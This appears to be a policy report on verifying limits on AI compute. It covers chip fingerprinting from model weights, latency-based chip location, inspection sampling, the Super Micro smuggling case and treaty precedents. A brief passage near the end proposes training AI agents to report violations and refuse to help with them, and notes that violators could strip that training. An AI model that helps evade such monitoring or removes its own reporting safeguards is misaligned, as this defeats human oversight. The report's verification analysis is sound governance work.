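Banks can see payments that sellers cannot. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) puts the wire transfers from China in the Houston case at $50 million. The money reached Hao Global through intermediaries in several Asian countries. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount.

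American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and the law lets them share information about possible money laundering. These reports are meant to flag customers such as a small company that passes foreign money straight to a chip seller. In the Houston case, however, a tip exposed the warehouse, according to The Wire China. The payments mainly help to prove who the customers were. Such payments would be weaker evidence against a government that bought domestic chips through its own banks.

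### Identifying chips from published models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to find out, without tracking shipments, which chips a developer used. Developers fill a new model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. The software generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the chip divides the work among many parallel threads.

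The number of threads depends on the chip. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes a simplified example from DePue. In a job with 48 threads, one thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81. The real figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, are 132 processing units with 2,048 threads each for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 148 or 152 units for Blackwell chips.

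Training overwrites most of the original numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols absent from the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

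DePue then tested the result on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 did not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had announced their hardware, and it matched the announcement every time. With so few models, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, and these developers had no reason to disguise their chips. The main alternative explanation is an AMD chip, the MI300X, with some of its units switched off. DePue ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from small numerical differences and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

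The match is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips when they created the models, but it does not prove that they used those chips for the rest of the training. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the report's statement that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export rules. Smuggled and rented chips produce the same numbers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that for Kimi K3, Moonshot either smuggled Blackwells into China or used them remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer.

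DePue estimates that Kimi K3 needed about 4,500 Blackwells for two to three months, though the estimate depends on assumptions about efficiency and training data. Epoch AI's conversion implies about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell, so the cluster would equal roughly 11,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it would have performed 2 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds one of the proposed treaty limits, and the cluster is barely larger than the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to get much worse.

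A government could easily hide a project from this test by keeping the model secret, since the test requires a published copy, or by creating the starting values on a different chip. The test seems most useful for checking a developer's declaration about a model it has already released.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A trusted server at a known place could also check a chip's location after delivery. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Advanced AI chips already hold such keys. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply returns within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

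Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high" and the method itself as "not invasive". They cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell.

An owner can slow the replies to obscure a chip's position, but they would then not show that the chip was at its authorized site. Faster private cables are a greater danger if the verifier sets a generous time limit to allow for slow internet connections. An attacker could also take over the trusted servers. A chip in a warehouse, or in a secret data center without an outside connection, sends no reply. A missing reply can at most give inspectors a reason to visit, and only if a registry shows where the chip should be.

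US law does not yet require location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require them, using whatever techniques are feasible when the law takes effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and senators later added a version to their annual defense bill. The requirement would apply only to American exports, so it would not cover Huawei's chips.

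## On-site inspection

A mismatched invoice or a missing signal can lead a verifier to suspect a particular building, but someone still has to go there and look for the chips. Governments have little experience inspecting AI hardware, and most of it comes from American export officers visiting foreign customers. In the best-documented case, smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers for the officers to inspect.

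### Three jobs for inspectors

Inspectors can confirm what a declared site holds, monitor it afterwards, or visit an undeclared site. These tasks need different legal powers and very different numbers of staff.

| Job | Question | What inspectors do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a declared site | Does it hold the chips its owner reported? | Count chips, read serial numbers, test a sample | Counting visits under the INF and New START missile treaties |
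| Watching a declared site | Has anything changed since the last visit? | Stay on site, or leave seals and cameras | Nuclear plants; missile factory gates |
| Visiting a suspected site | Are there chips here that nobody reported? | Arrive at short notice and negotiate entry | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

Scher and colleagues would use all three in their draft treaty. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, because the group thinks reliable checks on chip use probably require it. Visits could become rarer once tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips is ready. Challenge inspections, made at short notice to undeclared sites, would help to find unreported chips. Their results would be easy to judge under the proposed cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, since three servers with eight H100s each would exceed it regardless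 of what they were calculating.

Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories and AI companies. At the factories, inspectors would count production and check that new chips met any agreed design rules. At the companies, they would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code.

Staffing depends most on whether inspectors visit sites periodically or watch them continuously. Sending four inspectors to each of the 403 American hyperscale sites for one week a year would take about 35 people. Keeping one inspector on duty at every site around the clock would take about 2,000, since each post needs roughly five people to cover nights, weekends and leave. Cameras and seals are attractive mainly because they reduce the staff needed for continuous monitoring.

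### A visit to a declared data center

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection step by step. They wrote the procedure for exported chips, but most of it would suit a treaty.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the export license, the end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the logs showing when the chips arrived. It also provides the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Inspectors need the inventory to confirm that the right chips are present.

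Licenses and export filings show BIS how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are at a particular site today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does require such logs, and two reports a year, from foreign data centers that it has approved in advance under its "validated end user" program. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could extend the requirement to others.

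On arrival, inspectors compare the escorts' identities with the list. They check the site's equipment database against the reported inventory and read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. They look for signs that someone has moved or replaced a label, and test that the machines work. A forger can copy a serial number, so the strongest test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a message with its built-in secret key, the same key that location checks use. This takes longer than reading a label, and Avellar and Grunewald would use it to confirm the quicker check.

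Inspectors then photograph the equipment, with the time and place recorded in each picture, and write a report. It lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and the recommended follow-up.

A site visit can expose a false declaration even without good records. If a company has supposedly bought 10,000 chips but its only building could not house them, the inspector has found a probable violation without checking any serial numbers.

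### How many chips to check

Checking all 100,000 chips at a large site would take one person about eight years at ten minutes per chip. Inspectors therefore have to check a sample, which requires fewer checks than one might expect.

Suppose that 5% of the chips are missing. Each random check has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 60 checks in a row all do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. Sixty checks would therefore find at least one gap with a probability of about 95%. In general:

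chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

The required sample size depends heavily on the share of chips missing and very little on the size of the site. The table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 H100s. The last row includes a small correction because its sample is a large part of the site.

| Chips missing | Share of the site | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time the missing chips need for a 10^24 FLOP run at 40% utilization |
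|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 60 | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 290 days |
| 16 | 0.016% | 17,000 | 5 years |

Three hundred checks would take about 50 hours, so a small team could finish them in a few days. An inspectorate could detect the removal of enough chips to break the lowest proposed limit within a month. It could not enforce a 16-chip limit by sampling at large sites, so it would need to control the exits instead.

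Smugglers remove whole servers, so inspectors should make each of the 60 checks on a different server. Checking all eight chips in each of eight servers would take 64 checks but reveal little more than checking one chip in each.

Some chips listed in a site's records are missing only because staff have replaced them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If its records ran a month behind, about 37 listed chips would be absent at any time, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about one time in ten. A single missing serial number is therefore a reason to ask for the repair record before accusing anyone.

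The formula also assumes that a replica never passes inspection. If replicas passed half the time, 60 checks at a site with 5% of its chips missing would have a 78% chance of finding a gap instead of 95%, and if they always passed, no number of checks would find one.

### Asking for chips back

A verifier can also have chips sent in instead of visiting them. Under a random return request, BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Owners would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to hide where a package came from. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as on-site inspection, but nobody uses it yet for export controls.

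Malaysia imported an estimated 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. A sample of 60 return requests would probably reveal that chips were missing if 5% of them, or 13,750, had left the country. A sample of 300 would probably reveal it if 1%, or 2,750, had left. If these chips fail at the supercomputing center's rate, Malaysian data centers already replace about 1,200 of them a year, so 300 requests would be a noticeable but modest addition. BIS could lend owners replacements from a reserve.

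The deadline is the weak point because it could give a smuggler time to return missing chips. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler who had diverted 5% of a stock would expect only about three of the 60 requested chips to be missing, and might manage to bring them back in two days, but one who had diverted the whole stock would have to find and return all 60.

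Owners could also put the requested serial number on another chip, so embassy staff would have to recognize replaced labels and, preferably, switch the chip on and check its secret key. Avellar and Grunewald would begin with a few countries where they see a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The method also depends on a complete registry. For chips that China makes itself, a treaty would need a neutral collection point and a registry that both governments trusted.

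### Cameras and video visits

Cameras let inspectors watch a site between visits. The IAEA houses its cameras at nuclear sites in containers that reveal tampering, and after the 1991 Gulf War UN inspectors mounted remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi test stands for missile engines. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras that attach to each image the time, the place and a digital certificate proving which device took it. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who covered it. IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most suitable commercial model they found records time and place in the required way.

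Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee could carry one through the building while a remote auditor gave directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code chosen a moment earlier. These unpredictable requests are meant to defeat prerecorded footage and video that AI generates in real time. Laser scanners, which nuclear sites use to detect movement around guarded items, could add a further safeguard, because a cheat would have to fool them as well as the cameras.

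Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection "medium". The safeguards help confirm that the picture is live and comes from the right building, but they do much less to show that the objects in it are real servers.

### The Super Micro indictment

US prosecutors allege an attempt to fool these checks. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, names three defendants. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, Steven Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

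According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for their own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan and then to the company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the $31,000 per chip typical of such servers, that would be about 16,000 chips.

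According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the customer's growth, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly controlled the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data center space for its purchases.

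For an August 2025 audit, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, physical copies that did not work. It allegedly staged thousands of them over the course of the scheme. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports from the indictment that Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to an auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that the customer had paid for.

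The US Commerce Department sent its own officer in December 2025. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, attached these to the dummies, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun allegedly lied to the officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

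The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it fooled the officer. Prosecutors filed charges about three months later. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

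### What inspectors can learn from it

Checking more serial numbers would not have helped in the warehouse, because every number would have been in place even if all the real servers were gone. In that case, one reliable test of any box would have shown that they were missing. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should physically test whether equipment works, examine the stickers for tampering and check the identity of everyone who meets them.

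The case also suggests that inspectors should be suspicious of servers in storage. A server in a sealed box cannot sign a message, and a warehouse may lack the power to run it. An inspector could choose a few boxes at random and take them somewhere with enough electricity to start the servers. A license could also require the buyer to install the chips by a set date, after which boxed servers would count as a discrepancy. Even without a deadline, a large stock in boxes would be suspicious, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

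The false leases could have been checked without access to the servers. At $31,000 per chip, $2.5 billion buys about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers, which would draw roughly 95 MW. Very few companies in Southeast Asia can draw that much power, and a data center of that size would be visible in satellite images. Asking for electricity bills or checking satellite images of the address on the lease would have been an easy way to test the customer's story.

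The alleged auditor problem also affects who should do the inspecting. Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors accredited by BIS to do much of the work because the agency has too few people. But an auditor hired by the seller has a reason to please it, and in this case a senior executive allegedly wanted the audits to fail. Accreditation would help if BIS assigned the auditors and sometimes repeated their visits.

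### How many inspections BIS can do

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. Analysts in the United States pick shipments that look risky, and export control officers, most of them posted at embassies, visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. They rate the result "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". A check is unverified if the buyer refuses to cooperate or the officer cannot find the goods.

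The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of all the checks. Axios (2025) reported 12 such officers in June 2025, which would mean about 135 checks each that year. The checks cover every kind of controlled export, and the report does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

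The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the bureau's on-site checks in China and Hong Kong. In the five fiscal years to 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a check, or about one in 14,600. Ninety-nine of those checks were still open in the agency's system, some for years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Another 13 had unsatisfactory results, but analysts had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the software cannot alert them to overdue cases and they have to look up each one by hand. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations.

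A random sample of 642 shipments would be enough to show whether diversion is common, since it would almost certainly include some diverted goods if even 1% of exports were diverted. But it is far too small to deter a particular smuggler, who with 100 shipments among the 9.35 million would face a less than 1% chance that BIS checked any of them. The analysts raise that chance by choosing risky shipments to check.

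The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is growing. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, counted 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports an enacted budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and a request of $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. The request would also raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Congress decides how much of this BIS receives. A treaty would require additional inspectors trained for data centers, and BIS has little room to provide them under its current workload.

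### What earlier treaties show

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings, some in the same complex. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure partly on the IAEA's reliance on checking individual facilities. The IAEA has since moved to judging each state as a whole, using many sources of information. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, also gives it access to more places at short notice and lets it take environmental samples.

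Nuclear inspectors can use cotton swabs to pick up traces of uranium enrichment long afterwards, but AI inspectors would have no equivalent tool. A training run leaves no such residue in the building, so once a violator has removed the chips, an inspector would find only an oversized power supply and some cooling equipment.

A state can refuse an inspection, as North Korea did in 1993. The IAEA had demanded to see two suspected nuclear waste sites after its measurements contradicted North Korea's declaration and satellite images pointed to the locations. Instead of granting access, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The demand had exposed a probable violation, but other governments had to decide how to respond.

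The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. Each also kept resident inspectors beside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors checked what left through the gate, using X-ray equipment where necessary. They did not tour the production line.

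A similar gate check would suit a chip factory, where the verifier wants to know how many packages leave but not how the factory makes them. The INF treaty's factory inspections worked as intended, but inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence, and there were no inspectors left to check the claim. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

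**New START**, a treaty between the United States and Russia in force from 2011, comes closest to the sampling procedure for chips. Each missile had its own identifying number, the two governments exchanged inventories, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built.

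The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused in August 2022 to let them restart. The treaty expired in February 2026. Eighteen visits a year were enough because missile silos are few and do not move. AI servers are much easier to move, since a van can carry a dozen of them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, despite repeated accusations of cheating. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing loses credibility, may face a retaliatory request, and may help a guilty state clear its name. The power to demand inspections might still have deterred violations, but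 there is no way to measure that from its record.

The convention's timetable would also be slow for AI. The host may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them past the site's perimeter. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 16 tonnes in total. A few trucks could remove them in a night. The convention lets inspectors watch the exits while negotiations continue, but an AI treaty would need this monitoring to start as soon as an inspection is requested.

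### What a visit cannot show

Inspectors can count the chips at a site without learning which model, if any, the chips are training. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Interviews and company records might reveal the run, but a government that had ordered it could coach the staff and falsify the records beforehand.

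If the chips are switched off, inspectors do not need to determine what they are computing. To verify a shutdown, inspectors would first take a full inventory while the site was running, because they cannot confirm the identity of a chip without power, and unpowered servers are easy to fake. After watching the operator disconnect the racks, they would put tamper-evident seals on the racks and electrical switches and install meters and cameras. They would return without warning to check the seals, while thermal satellites monitored the site for warm equipment between visits.

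Power meters have to be on the circuits that feed the racks, where they should read zero if the chips are off. A 100 MW site with its chips off might still draw 1 MW for lights, pumps and alarms, and a meter at the site's boundary could not distinguish that from 1,000 H100s running.

A full shutdown is easy to verify, but it would stop permitted services along with forbidden training, because the chips that train new models also run the models that answer users' questions. Shutdown therefore suits an agreement to halt development better than one that caps the size of training runs. A partial shutdown would seal only some of the racks to limit how many chips could run, but the verifier would be unable to tell what the remaining chips were doing.

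### Access and secrecy

The main objection to inspection is that a state that sees enough to know its rival is complying may also see weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. It arose in the 1963 test-ban talks, because the proposed inspections could also have been used for spying.

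An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applied the argument to AI, using a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other facilities, so states can verify them with little intrusion. Verifying limits on biological weapons is more intrusive, because a fermenter could produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the surrounding plant may contain trade secrets. Data centers fall in between, because they are conspicuous but one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

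The objection that inspections expose secrets is stronger for some inspections than for others. Counting chips at a commercial data center reveals little beyond what a rival can already estimate, since outside analysts can judge the power capacity of many large sites from satellite images. A site that has been sealed and shut down has no work in progress to observe. Checking what a running cluster is computing would expose far more, and a challenge inspection at a military base could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

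The usual way to protect a host's secrets during an inspection is managed access, which lets the host hide what the inspector does not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit access to rooms the inspectors pick at random. New START applied the same principle by letting hosts cover warheads during inspections. A data center could cover its screens, network equipment and customer labels while inspectors chose racks at random and tested chips with devices that both sides had examined beforehand.

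A data center's secrets often overlap with the evidence of a violation. The cables between servers help inspectors judge whether thousands of chips could work on one large training run, but inspectors who see them also learn how the operator builds its clusters. The number of chips is sensitive too if a government wants to hide how much compute its military has. But if hosts are allowed to cover whatever they like, they could conceal replicas and defeat the tests that the Super Micro case calls for.

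A War on the Rocks article adds that better analysis can expose secrets as well as cheating. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the data and study it later with stronger AI. The article therefore proposes letting the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that no one yet knows whether such a system could be built to withstand a determined government. Hiding more from inspectors also leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand further access.

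The article assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises and expect neither side's lead to last. A government that thought a lead in AI would bring a permanent advantage would have much less reason to let inspectors in, even if managed access protected all its secrets.

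## Human sources, whistleblowers and intercepted communications

An inspector can count the servers in a building without learning what they are for, but the people who work there usually know. Satellite images can also show a building without revealing its purpose. In 2005 American analysts noticed a large, plain building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria and could not tell what it was. In spring 2007 they obtained photographs of the interior and identified it as a nuclear reactor, which Syria had been building since about 2001. Israel bombed it that September.

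An insider at an AI project could tell a verifier who uses a cluster, whether a training run exceeds the limit, and whether a declared program has a secret counterpart. Insiders matter most if an agreement restricts research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s fit in one server, which satellites, power monitoring and customs checks are unlikely to detect.

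### How a verifier can reach insiders

| Source | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Someone stays in the job and secretly reports to a foreign agency | The host's security service may catch the agent |
| Defector | Someone leaves the country and describes the program | The information ages, and the defector may exaggerate |
| Whistleblower | An employee reports a violation through a channel meant for this | The employee must recognize a violation and reach the channel safely |
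| Formal interview | Inspectors question staff with the host's consent | The host can coach or frighten the staff |
| Public traces | Job advertisements, publications and travel reveal a project by accident | Most traces have innocent explanations |

Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. A false declaration about a known data center involves the researchers, the officials who ordered the deception, and any specialists who defeat monitoring equipment. A secret data center also involves builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip and power suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Hiding the data center from satellites can involve more people. For instance, a violator who put it underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers.

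A gap in the public record can reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The same sign would be weaker for AI, because leading companies already publish little about their methods. It would also produce many false leads. If 20,000 researchers could contribute to frontier AI and 5% of them changed jobs or stopped publishing each year, a verifier would have 1,000 names to check, and a covert project that recruited 100 of them would account for only a tenth.

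### How many people a covert project needs

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that described three models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who would know about a secret project. OpenAI's list, for example, excludes the Microsoft staff who supported the computers that trained GPT-4. But a covert team might need fewer people, because it could copy published methods and would not need to build a commercial product.

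A hidden site with four people on duty around the clock would need about 20 operators. Builders, buyers, guards and officials might add from a few dozen to several hundred people, but there are no good counts of them. A covert project on the scale of GPT-4 would therefore probably involve 300 to 1,000 people.

A secret national AI project needs far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and most of them built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. An AI project can buy finished chips, or take them from a company that already owns them, so fewer people need to know about it.

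### Why exposure grows with staff and time

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might automate AI research in secret, gives two reasons to expect leaks. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* holds that the risk rises with the number of people who know and with the importance of what they are hiding. The formula for sampling chips at a data center also shows the effect of numbers. If each person has the same small chance of exposing the project in any year, and people act independently, then:

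chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

| Project | Person-years | If 1 in 1,000 people talks each year | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people for 2 years | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 300 people for 2 years | 600 | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 people for 3 years | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

Doubling the length of a secret AI project raises the chance of a leak as much as doubling its staff. The yearly chance that any one person leaks matters just as much, but nobody has measured it for such a project. A leak also helps verification only if the information reaches the verifier and the verifier believes it.

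### What keeps people quiet

Some staff will support the project. Engineers who think their country is in a race may see secrecy as a duty, and a government can select people who feel that way. Secrets can still leak, though they may reach only some rivals. The FBI checked the backgrounds of Manhattan Project employees, but the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets to the Soviet Union for ideological reasons. Germany and Japan learned little.

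AI developers may have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, observes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, that many potential sources have doubts about their own work. Some care less about whether the United States or China wins than about whether AI endangers everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. But signing a public letter is legal and carries much less risk than reporting a state secret to a foreign government.

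Fear deters people from reporting even projects they object to. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China's security services had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. A government can also watch a small team closely and threaten relatives who stay behind when an employee travels.

Secret projects also divide work into compartments, so few people understand the whole. An electrician at a data center may not know whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare what they know with what their employer declared. An operator who had never heard of a secret model could still report that a hall was running at full power in a month when its owner had declared it idle.

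AI agents could weaken this method more than any of these precautions. If they reduced a project's 280 developers to 30, and its 20 operators remained, 50 people would know about the project instead of 300. At the higher leak rate in the table above, the chance of exposure over two years would fall from 45% to 10%. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a simple forecast by the research group METR that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

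Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, builders and maintenance staff. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that governments could monitor AI agents far more closely than people without raising the same objections about privacy and rights. Such monitoring would work at declared companies, but not on a hidden server whose owner controls the agents and their logs.

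### What past cases show

Insiders and exiles have helped expose several secret weapons programs, often after long delays.

| Program | Start | Exposure | Delay | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons agency | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years | A defector |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Revived in 1985 | 1995 | 10 years | Import records, then a defector |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exile group |
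| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs of the interior |

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its program, much of it through a nominally civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no inside account of the whole program until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program in 1992.

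Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put its staff at about 30,000. They worked roughly 450,000 person-years over 15 years before a senior insider gave the West a full account. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have a less than 1% chance of exposure in three years. This estimate is too low, since most of those 30,000 did not know about the weapons and emigrating was difficult. The case is still strong evidence that a large staff does not guarantee a leak.

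UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The inspectors had already found that Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria, and in July Iraq had admitted making biological agents. After Kamel left, Iraq also admitted loading the agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel himself told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. This part of his account became public only shortly before the 2003 invasion, and it turned out to be largely right.

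The discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows how hard it can be to credit a find to one source. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, described a secret nuclear site there. Outside analysts then identified it in satellite images as an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. US agencies were reportedly already watching the site, and according to some accounts a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. The plant was about two years old by then, but Iran had begun working on enrichment in 1985.

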